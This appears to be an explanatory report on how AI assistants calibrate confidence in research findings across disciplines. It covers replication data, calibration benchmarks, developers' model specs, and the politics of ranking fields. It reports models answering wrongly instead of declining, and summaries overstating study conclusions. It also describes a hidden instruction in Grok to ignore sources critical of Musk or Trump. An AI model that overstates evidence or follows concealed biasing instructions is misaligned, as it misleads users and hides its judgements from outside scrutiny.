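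### Checking a claim instead of forecasting it

An assistant that can run code does not have to rely on a forecast. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse data for studies from SCORE, using the original data where possible. In the 169 studies where it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, but its estimate was within 0.05 Cohen's d of the original effect size in only 24% of them.

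Human analysts had already reanalyzed 82 of the studies. The model agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of these and the analysts in 83%, but closer agreement doesn't mean the model was more accurate. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones and only 0.11 with the analysts' estimates. Holtdirk and colleagues caution that the model may have followed the paper's approach more closely than independent analysts would. A reanalysis can catch mistakes in the original calculation, but in SCORE's data the result of such a check was only weakly related to whether the finding replicated.

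Replication itself is harder to automate. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 SCORE claims, of which 20 had replicated and 19 had not. The agents, which ran on GPT-5 and older models, were good at planning and running analyses but had trouble finding new data to test the claims on. For claims that require a new experiment, someone would still have to recruit the participants.

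### What is left for a field-based default

The table uses the Brier score to compare these skills with knowledge of the field. It shows roughly how much each improves on giving every claim the average replication rate. For the contest, the calculation assumes a forecaster knows only whether a claim is in the top-rated fifth, the bottom-rated fifth or the middle, and gives each claim its group's actual replication rate. For the experts, it assumes they are right 70% to 75% of the time and state that level of confidence.

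| What the forecaster knows | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| The paper's discipline, in SCORE | 0.002 |
| Machine scores, round 1 | Less than 0.001 |
| Machine scores, round 2 | 0.020 |
| Machine scores, round 3 | 0.010 |
| SCORE experts' verdicts | 0.04 to 0.06 |

Knowing the discipline helps so little because most of the papers that Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tested came from disciplines with similar replication rates. The machine scores helped about ten times as much in round 2 and about five times as much in round 3, although with 41 claims, luck could account for much of the round 3 result. The figures for the discipline and the contest rely on hindsight, so a real forecaster would gain less.

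A default is still useful when an assistant is weak at judging individual claims, because ranking claims doesn't give their probabilities. An assistant may correctly judge one study more trustworthy than another without knowing whether the better one is 40% or 80% likely to replicate. It needs the base rate for similar claims to estimate that. It could use one base rate for the six social sciences with little loss of accuracy, but it would need a separate one for preclinical cancer research.

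The default also limits how far an assistant should shift its confidence after only reading a paper. Even in the contest's best round, 78% of the top-rated fifth of claims replicated, as did 33% of the bottom-rated fifth. An assistant with similar skill has little basis for confidence above about 80% or below about 30% in a new social science claim that nobody has retested. In a field where it has seen few replication results, it should stay closer to the average.

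The assistant could start at about 50% for the unrepeated psychology experiment. It might go up to 75% if the sample is large and the p-value tiny, or down to about 35% if the sample is small and the result barely significant. A successful independent replication would change its confidence more than either, from 50% to about 94% by the earlier calculation.

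## How assistants' confidence varies by subject today

Today's assistants are more reliable in some subjects than in others, but the order doesn't match the disciplines' reputations. On exam questions in early 2026, the confidence of 33 models predicted their mistakes less well in natural science than in applied and professional subjects. Most such tests use questions with an agreed answer, so they measure how well a model has learned a field, not how often those answers are correct. The few tests of how models handle new research suggest that many models state findings more broadly than the researchers did.

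### Knowing an answer and guessing one

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of whether models know facts and admit when they don't. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, such as health, law, and humanities and social sciences. The models have no web access, and the prompt asks them to admit ignorance rather than give a wrong answer. Declining to answer costs nothing:

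Score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

In late 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But when GPT-5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining, so it was wrong on about half of the test. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the best score, 4.8, because it declined to answer more often.

Accuracy has since risen a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, with 79% accuracy and a score of 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly rather than declining to answer, is therefore more than half. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4%. A model with little knowledge can also achieve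 a low rate by declining often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

Different models lead in different subjects. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 in business; and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis charts the current scores by domain, with colors running from green for the best model in a domain to red for the worst. The chart can help someone choose a model for legal questions, but it doesn't show whether that model is more reliable on law than on health. The raw scores would also be a poor guide to differences between subjects, because a domain's score depends on how obscure its questions are.

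### Confidence in right and wrong answers

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each model stated its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

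| Subject group | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

On the applied questions, the models were least accurate, at 83%, but best at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones. They were significantly better at this in applied subjects than in every other group except factual recall. No other difference between groups was significant, so the order in the middle of the table is not reliable.

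The results are also too noisy to show how a single model varies across subjects. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random, a model's pattern in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other, with a typical correlation of 0.16. Strong models make few mistakes, so the typical AUC for one model in one subject group is based on only about 20 wrong answers. A developer couldn't safely use these figures to make one model more cautious about chemistry than about law.

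Stated percentages can be wrong even when the AUC is high. *I-CALM* (2026) reports calibration by subject for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam. The table shows results for four subjects under one of the five prompts. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

| Subject | Wrong answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
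|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 27% | 18 points | 0.22 |
| Physics | 37% | 30 points | 0.29 |
| History | 44% | 35 points | 0.36 |
| Law | 61% | 44 points | 0.43 |

The model beat the score of 0.25 that it would have got by always saying 50% only in psychology. It was more overconfident in physics than in psychology, but the physics questions were also harder for it, so the gap isn't evidence of a problem with physics itself. From row to row, its calibration worsened as its accuracy fell.

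Even within one subject, models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. To separate difficulty from subject, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to say how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities came from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the real probability was about 10%. With wider ranges, which are easier to get right, the models tended towards underconfidence.

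The five models that reason before answering did much better on this task. Their average confidence was 53.5%, close to the real probability of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence, while the real probability was 52.8%. Newer models may therefore show smaller differences between subjects than GPT-4o mini did.

Models also decline to answer more readily in some subjects than in others. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that they declined most readily on AA-Omniscience questions and on moral reasoning. Low accuracy can't fully explain this, because they did better on the moral questions than on very hard science and mathematics. When forced to answer, one model matched the expected answer on 44% of the moral questions, 13% of the mathematics questions and 9% of the science questions.

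### Correcting each subject's average

A developer could measure how overconfident a model is in each subject and lower its confidence accordingly. This needs representative questions from every subject, and errors can still go unnoticed when the averages are good. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) looks at answers with 90% to 100% confidence in six MMLU subjects, including nutrition and applied ethics. It shows that cues in a model's written reasoning can reveal errors that its overall calibration does not.

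Correcting a model's calibration can also make its confidence less useful. Social scientists increasingly use models to score texts, for example on how polite an email is. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) compared eight models with human raters on 14 kinds of scoring. GPT-5-mini's scores followed the human ones most closely, but its calibration error was 47 points. Standard corrections cut errors of more than 40 points to less than 3, mostly by moving every answer's confidence close to the average accuracy. The corrected confidence barely distinguished good answers from bad ones, as happens when an assistant gives every claim its field's base rate.

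Relying on a model's uncorrected confidence also made one research estimate worse. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano score the minutes of US central bank meetings, then estimated how strongly the bank's stance followed inflation. The coefficient was 0.086 with human scores and 0.048 with the model's. Keeping only the sentences on which the model was more than 90% confident moved the estimate further from the human-based figure, to 0.026, so a researcher who trusted the model's confidence would have understated the effect.

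### Exam answers and true claims

All these tests compare a model's answers with an answer key based on what specialists or human raters already accept. Suppose an exam asks what 100 published psychology experiments found, and a model gives the textbook answer to 95 of them, stating 95% confidence each time. On this exam, the model is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.05. But if only half of the findings are true and the model is just as sure that each one is true, its Brier score for whether the findings are true, which the exam doesn't measure, is 0.45. That is far worse than it would get by always saying 50%.

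Exam writers also avoid the questions for which default confidence matters most. AA-Omniscience includes only questions with a single, short answer, such as a name, date or number. It could ask for the date of a telegram from July 1914, but not who was mainly to blame for the First World War. Textbook exams likewise cover many more settled findings, such as the Stroop effect, than newly published ones.

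*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports calibration for three models trained on judgements of which research a discipline values. The average calibration error ranged from 10 points in communication research to 20 in management. Even a model with no error would predict only what a field values, not what is true, since a valued finding can still fail to replicate.

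Replication contests and EDB-Bio avoid the problem by scoring answers against the results of later experiments. The exam results don't show how a model would do on such a test, so a developer who reports good calibration on MMLU has not shown that the model can judge how much to trust a new paper.

### Summaries that go further than the study

Many people meet new research through an assistant's summary, which can add confidence without stating any percentage. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They used 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

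- It described a whole category, as in "statins reduce heart attacks", without saying how many people or which ones.
- It used the present tense, as if the result held beyond the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses and the 26-week time frame.

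The table shows what share of the 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, had a generalised conclusion. For the last column, the model was instructed not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across all models given that prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with those medical experts had written for other doctors. The models' odds of generalising were nearly five times the experts'.

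Only 20 of the medical abstracts had generalised conclusions, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals. When GPT-4 Turbo was simply asked for summaries, the medical figure rose to 50 and the science figure only to 91. Leading medical journals prefer authors to report results in the past tense, which is more cautious, and the summaries removed much of that caution. Someone who read only the summaries would see less of the difference in caution between the two fields.

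Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether summaries were faithful to their sources, not whether they were true. A summary that changes "reduced" to "reduces" counts as an overgeneralisation even if twenty trials support the general claim. The models they tested are out of date, but the newer ones in their sample tended to do worse than the older ones, so we can't assume that later models have fixed the problem.

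Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in later models, although they tested ratings rather than summaries. In *Generics in science communication*, they showed 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and biomedicine to 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. On a five-point credibility scale, psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the findings about 0.2 points lower than laypeople did. DeepSeek rated them 0.7 points higher than laypeople did, and ChatGPT-5 rated them one point higher.

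These models were therefore less sceptical of research in the two fields than the specialists were. The models may still have been right, because the findings came from leading journals and some, such as the benefit of statins, are well established. The experiment doesn't show whether the models trusted psychology less than medicine, since Peters and colleagues reported the ratings for both fields together.

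### How readers respond to hedges

In the same experiment, each finding appeared as a flat statement in the present tense, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Hedging lowered a finding's credibility by 0.14 points, while the past tense raised it by 0.05. Both lowered readers' ratings of how many people the finding applied to, hedging by 0.30 points and the past tense by 0.36. An assistant can thus report a finding in the past tense to narrow the claim without making it sound doubtful.

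When asked how to report a significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of people chose "this study suggests", and many objected that "might" conveys almost no information. Only 6% chose the unhedged statement. ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its answers because it was "confident" and easy for non-experts to use, while DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests".

Ratings like these don't show whether people act on a wrong answer. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Field-based hedges are usually impersonal, so an assistant that says the evidence in psychology is mixed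 may prevent less overreliance than one that admits it hasn't checked the study.

In a 2025 paper, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how accurate models' answers were, and that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though those answers were no more accurate. If an assistant writes three paragraphs about a medical trial and one sentence about a historical claim, readers may trust the medical answer more just because it is longer.

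### Differences that nobody chose

A developer can make an assistant's confidence vary by subject without intending to. One possible source is the training text, which contains opinions about the disciplines as well as the hedging habits that Hyland counted. For example, newspapers and blogs have discussed psychology's failed replications for more than a decade. A model could learn from them to doubt psychology in general, including the Stroop effect, but not to doubt mouse experiments, whose problems get less attention outside biology.

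Developers often train models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and this may also contribute to overconfidence. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, which would teach a model to drop qualifications. They did not test this explanation, but it fits OpenAI's 2023 report that GPT-4 was well calibrated on MMLU questions before this stage of training and less so afterwards.

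The effect could easily vary by subject. A rater who knows no medicine may reward a fluent, definite answer about a drug, but mark down an equally definite answer about the minimum wage because it sounds partisan. After many such ratings, the model would give confident answers about medicine and hedged ones about economics, although no one had compared the evidence in the two fields. Training on questions with checkable answers could add to the differences between subjects, because mathematics has far more of these questions than history.

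These explanations are plausible but unproven. The benchmarks compare subjects that also differ in difficulty and question style, so they can't isolate the effect of a field's name. Researchers could isolate it by giving a model the same study several times, varying only the discipline on the label, and checking whether the model's confidence changes.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules mostly leave it to the model to decide how firmly to state a claim. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, rejects help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt". It asks for calibrated confidence, allows Claude to disagree with experts for good reason, and warns against making people's views more uniform. It says Anthropic may issue extra guidance on medical advice and cybersecurity,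 but the reason is how Claude should handle such requests rather than how reliable the research is.

This comes closest to the claim-based view, since a model can have good reason to disagree with experts only if it weighs the evidence itself. The concern about uniform views also fits the standards-based view, under which an assistant discussing history should explain competing interpretations instead of choosing one for everybody.

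Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, so a table of default confidence by discipline would fit poorly in their document. They concede that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. This matters here because, without a stated default, an outsider can't tell whether a doubtful answer about a psychology experiment reflects a judgement about that experiment or a bias against psychology.

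OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". Editions from 2024 and 2025 ranked responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking applies equally to physics and history, and it treats both needless hedging and false confidence as faults.

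In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and retired much of the detailed style guidance. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Like Anthropic's approach, OpenAI's is closest to the claim-based view and leaves the model to work out how firmly to state a claim based on a single study.

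Google and xAI have differed more over how far to trust specialists. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app have ruled out harmful medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus. This rule singles out medicine and, like the standards-based view, relies on what the discipline's specialists accept. But it is meant to prevent harm, and it gives no guidance on medical questions where specialists disagree. In May 2025, xAI published instructions telling its model Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". This is a version of the claim-based view that gives little weight to expert agreement, which is risky for a model that can't judge the evidence well.

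None of these rules requires a model to start from a discipline's track record. Training text and ratings may still lead an assistant to behave as if it had such a rule, and its developer might not know which disciplines the assistant favours.

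## The political risks of an explicit ranking

A developer could measure its assistant's default confidence in new claims from each discipline and publish the results as a ranking. Outsiders could then compare those defaults with replication data, but they could also use the ranking in ways the developer never intended, such as arguing that a government should stop funding the lowest-ranked discipline. However, an assistant can favour some disciplines whether or not its developer admits it, and keeping the defaults secret would make them harder for outsiders to check.

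### Dismissing a whole field

Someone who dislikes a well-supported finding can cite its field's poor average record and ignore the evidence for the finding. Tobacco companies made similar arguments long before anyone measured replication rates. In 1969 an executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote that "doubt is our product". The company didn't have to prove smoking safe if it could keep the public unsure. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the same strategy, and some of the same scientists, through later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

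In the 1990s Philip Morris tried to change the standards of epidemiology. Studies had found that people who live with a smoker get lung cancer perhaps 20% to 30% more often than other non-smokers, a relative risk of 1.2 to 1.3. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, who studied the industry's internal documents, reported in 2001 that the company had promoted rules of "good epidemiology" under which a relative risk of 2 or less would count as weak evidence. Such rules would have let critics dismiss the research on second-hand smoke without finding a fault in it.

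The rule had some basis, because small relative risks in observational research often come from other differences between the groups, as with vitamin D and cancer. But dozens of studies had examined second-hand smoke, and nobody seriously disputed that the smoke contains carcinogens. The company was applying a low default confidence to a claim that already had strong evidence.

Concern about replication can serve the same purpose. In 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the "replication crisis" when it proposed to limit its use of studies whose data the public couldn't inspect. The rule threatened important research on air pollution and early death, which relied on confidential health records. Independent researchers had already obtained the data for one such study and confirmed its main results. John Ioannidis, whose work on false findings did much to publicise the problem,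 warned that the rule would practically eliminate science from the agency's decisions. A court struck down the rule in 2021.

Publishing instructions with the ranking probably wouldn't stop people from quoting it selectively. In the earlier example, strong evidence raised a default of 40% to 98.5%. Even if the developer printed both figures, people who wanted to dismiss the field would probably quote only the 40%.

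### The order on "gold standard science"

A fierce recent argument about scientific standards concerns *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. The order requires US agencies to do and use science that meets nine conditions. These include reproducibility, openness about error and uncertainty, freedom from conflicts of interest, and treating negative results as worthwhile.

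The order doesn't rank disciplines. It defines scientific information to include the behavioural and social sciences as well as the physical ones, and it requires officials to weigh each piece of evidence by its design, replicability, peer review and data. As written, this is close to the claim-based view.

Defenders of the executive order on "gold standard science" see it as overdue. *NAS Endorses "Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order*, from the National Association of Scholars, a conservative academic group, welcomes it as a commitment to reforms the group had long sought. *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, from the free-market think tank CEI, praises the order's protection for employees with dissenting scientific opinions. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued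 in the office's announcement (OSTP, 2025) that science behind federal decisions "must be beyond reproach". Many researchers who want better science would support most of the order's nine conditions.

Critics of Trump's Gold Standard Science rules object mainly to who enforces them. In each agency, a senior appointee handles alleged violations, can have scientific information corrected and can refer employees for discipline. The appointee may consult scientists but doesn't have to. IFLScience's *What Is Trump's Gold Standard Science Actually About* calls the selection of this person a de facto political choice. An appointee could demand exhaustive evidence for an unwelcome finding and very little for a welcome one, and both decisions would seem to follow the same rules.

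The order's reasons are also open to dispute. It states that confidence in scientists fell over the previous five years. FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, replies that confidence was below its pre-pandemic level but had begun to recover. The order's main examples are school reopening guidance that a teachers' union had edited, a worst-case forecast for right whales, and an extreme climate scenario. All three are complaints about how agencies used evidence, not about failed replications.

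The word "reproducible" causes another problem. In its guidance to agencies, OSTP (2025) defines it as the ability of independent researchers to test a hypothesis by several methods and consistently get results that confirm or refute it. That requires much more than repeating a calculation on the same data. No claim based on a single study could meet this definition, however good the study, so an official who applied the definition literally could reject almost any new research.

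*Tentative agreement on how science should be supported?* (Clancy, 2026) quotes the editor Ari Schulman, who describes two stories in the administration's science policy, one about restoring trust and solving the replication crisis and the other about a crackdown on diversity programmes and elite universities. Defenders and critics of the order can therefore both point to things the administration has done. The label has also spread to vaccine policy. In August 2026, the White House said that changes to childhood vaccination would align with "gold-standard science" (The New York Sun, *Trump Signs Executive Order Overhauling Childhood Vaccine Schedule*, 2026). Parents cannot tell from that phrase which trials support which vaccine.

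The dispute shows developers that criteria, like rankings, can be misused. But a ranking is easier to misuse because a critic can quote it without examining any studies.

### Cutting a field's funding

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American research, released its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* on 3 April 2026. The request proposed closing NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. *Design Choices for the Future of Social and Behavioral Sciences at NSF* (Pirtle, 2026) reports that funding for the directorate's programmes would fall from $216 million in fiscal 2024 to nothing, though a statistics centre would survive on a smaller budget. In August, NSF announced 12 calls for basic research, none of them for this directorate, according to COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026). Researchers and faculty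 have sued over the closure (Spitalniak, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*, 2026).

Other sciences have also lost funding, but a smaller share. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that between fiscal 2024 and 2026, NSF's funding fell by 40% for social science, 27% for biology and 17% for engineering.

None of this required a ranking by reliability. The budget request referred to ending "woke and weaponized" grant programmes, and politicians had singled out the social sciences long before they had replication rates to cite. Clancy (2026), in *Social science at the NSF*, recounts that some early drafts of the law creating NSF barred it from funding the social sciences. In 1981 Congress took back $10 million of the $33 million set aside for these fields, later restoring $1 million, and their inflation-adjusted funding didn't return to its 1980 level until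 1996. Brookings' *In Bad Faith* describes later attempts to restrict NSF, including a Republican leader's wish to limit it to the "hard sciences".

A ranking could make funding cuts easier to defend. In congressional testimony, Wood (2011) predicted that lawmakers would have to cut NSF's funding even for worthwhile social science and called for "a principle for triage" to choose among projects. A published list of default confidence levels would look like a principle for choosing among whole disciplines, especially if it came from an AI company that seemed to have no stake in the outcome.

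Funding fields according to their replication rates would be a bad principle, because a replication rate doesn't measure what research is worth. Pirtle notes that economists' work on game theory, some of it funded by NSF, led to auctions of radio spectrum that have raised more than $120 billion. A field's most reliable findings may also be its least useful. And a field with a poor record may need more money, since larger samples are expensive.

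Cuts could even make a low ranking accurate. If smaller budgets forced researchers to run smaller studies, a smaller share of their significant results would be true, as in the earlier hypothetical field where the share fell from 64% to 44%. An assistant that updated its defaults would then lower its confidence in the field, and a funder that relied on the assistant might cut the field's budget again.

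### A ranking that looks partisan

Academics in most fields in the United States lean left, but by very different amounts. In 2018 Mitchell Langbert published a count of Democratic and Republican registrations among professors at 51 leading liberal arts colleges.

| Field | Registered Democrats per Republican |
|---|---|
| Engineering | 1.6 |
| Economics | 5.5 |
| Physics | 6.2 |
| Political science | 8.2 |
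| Psychology | 16.8 |
| History | 17.4 |
| Biology | 20.8 |
| Sociology | 43.8 |

These colleges aren't typical of research as a whole. An earlier count at 40 leading universities, by Langbert and two colleagues, found similar ratios in economics and psychology but about 33 to 1 in history.

Physics and economics usually have better reputations than psychology and history, and their academics are also much less heavily Democratic. If an assistant published that ranking, some conservatives would take it as proof that left-wing fields produce bad research, and some liberals would take it as an attack. Participants at Pirtle's workshop on the future of NSF's social science raised a related worry, that scientists' reputation as liberals makes their funding a political target.

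Biology is more Democratic than psychology but has a better reputation, so it doesn't fit the pattern. The SCORE results don't fit it either, since economics had the lowest replication rate of the six disciplines and sociology was close to the average. Four or five disciplines are too few to show that politics makes no difference, but they don't support a ranking based on it.

In 2015 José Duarte and colleagues made a serious case that politics could matter. They argued that social psychologists, most of whom share the same politics, are less likely to notice errors in research that suits their politics. Diego Reinero and colleagues tested one consequence of this in 2020. Their team included Jarret Crawford, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, and people who doubted that bias had made the research less replicable. They asked doctoral students, and then members of the public, to rate how liberal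 or conservative the abstracts were for 194 psychology articles whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate.

Reinero and colleagues found that liberal findings replicated about as often as conservative ones, and the raters' own politics didn't change the result. There was modest evidence that research with a stronger slant in either direction replicated less often, but the strength of the original statistics predicted replication more consistently.

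Raters in the study saw only abstracts, so they couldn't detect slanted wording in questionnaires. The study also can't show which questions psychologists never asked. But it does suggest that an assistant should pay more attention to a paper's statistics than to which political side its findings favor, and that a developer shouldn't lower an assistant's default confidence in a discipline because of how its members vote.

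### Effects on trust

The public already trusts some kinds of scientists more than others. In 2024, Vukašin Gligorić and colleagues reported how much 2,780 Americans trusted 45 kinds of scientists. Respondents trusted most kinds fairly well, but political scientists and economists were among the least trusted. In a 2025 study of 7,800 Americans, Gligorić and colleagues found that conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did in all 35 occupations surveyed. The researchers tested five short interventions to raise conservatives' trust, and none worked.

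News of failed replications can lower trust further. In 2018 Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens studied 1,129 people, mostly Europeans. One group read about failed replications in psychology, a second also read about questionable research practices, and a third read about both and about proposed reforms. All three groups trusted past psychological research less than a control group did. The third group also trusted future research less than the control group did, although the reforms were meant to improve that research.

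In 2020, Tobias Wingen and colleagues similarly found in experiments that people who learned of low replication rates trusted psychology less. Explaining the failures, describing greater openness, or saying that replication rates had since recovered didn't clearly restore trust, though the samples were too small to rule out modest benefits. A developer shouldn't assume that a reassuring note under a ranking would cancel the ranking's effect on trust.

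Outside experiments, the effect may be weaker. Niels Mede and colleagues reported in 2021 that most people in a representative German survey hadn't heard of the replication crisis, and most saw replication as a sign that scientists check their work. Supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD were more inclined to say it showed that science can't be trusted. News of the crisis could therefore widen political differences in trust even if average trust hardly changed.

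Lower trust is sometimes justified. Someone who believes that 90% of new psychology findings will replicate, and learns that the figure is about half, should trust the next one less. The harm comes when the doubt spreads to claims that don't deserve it. A reader who sees psychology near the bottom of a list might start to doubt the Stroop effect. A ranking could also create too much trust, as when a reader sees medicine near the top and believes a report about mice. The experiments measured trust in psychology as a whole, so they can't show how often these errors happen. A developer could test whether seeing a ranking helps people tell settled claims from new ones.

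### One assistant, many readers

Suppose 10,000 teachers each misjudge psychology's reliability by about 20 percentage points, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, they average out to about 0.2 points, and pupils who compare what they were taught will notice that their teachers disagree. An assistant that is 20 points too low gives the same error to everyone who asks. Teachers' errors aren't independent, since many teachers read the same textbooks, but they still vary more than the errors of copies of one model.

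Governments have begun to take an interest in how models handle such judgements. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows US agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

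In December 2025, the budget office told agencies how to apply the order in memo M-26-04. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), as the memo is titled, requires agencies to ask every vendor for basic documents, such as the model's usage policy and a summary of its training and test results. Agencies can also ask about system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, particularly how these handle information that is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". They can ask for bias tests and for accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions as well.

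Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write these requirements into their purchasing rules. The memo covers new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones, but not national security systems. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, it expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Neither document specifies how confident a model should be about any discipline. The first principle is a reason against uniform confidence, because describing an unrepeated experiment as firmly as the Higgs boson would obscure the fact that the evidence is incomplete. The memo's reference to interpretation also fits the question of who was to blame for the First World War.

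The second principle gives developers a reason to disclose their defaults. The order lets vendors comply by being open about ideological judgements, for example by releasing the system prompt, specifications or test results. If an official decided that a low default confidence for sociology was ideological, a developer that had published it would have a better defence than one that had hidden it.

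But the order also shows how hard neutrality is to define. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" a threat to reliable AI, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that make it up. Researchers study both, and the strength of the evidence varies. In one American experiment, economists sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large companies, and applicants with distinctively Black names heard back less often. A 2013 review found that a popular test of unconscious bias predicted people's behaviour only weakly. It would be wrong for an assistant to treat all such research as either ideology or settled fact.

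A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract, and the order makes it pay for removing the model. Vendors might therefore hedge on politically sensitive subjects even where the evidence is good. The public could get the same hedges, because training one model is cheaper than training two. Hickok (2026) worries instead that the memo is too weak, because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts. Both problems could occur together, since a vendor could avoid controversial answers and still report excellent results on its own tests.

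### The costs of an unstated ranking

If a developer leaves its assistant's defaults unstated, outsiders can't easily correct them. Researchers could compare the 2019 forecasters' ranking of the social sciences with SCORE's results only because the forecasters had written it down. A model that learned a similar ranking from its training text could apply it for years, and each answer would look like a judgement about one study.

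Hidden rules also tend to be discovered, and they then look worse than if they had been disclosed. In February 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. A secret table that assigned lower confidence to certain disciplines would cause similar anger, even if the numbers were reasonable.

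If a developer tried to avoid the problem by having the assistant speak about every field with the same confidence, that would still favour somebody, because it makes a weak literature sound as good as a strong one. People with very different politics have complained about the results.

Critics of the drug industry, many of them on the left, have long objected that medical journals make treatments look better than they are. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on antidepressants with the records of the US drug regulator. In the journals, 94% of the trials had positive results, compared with 51% in the regulator's records. An assistant that trusted the journals would have misled patients in a way that profited the manufacturers.

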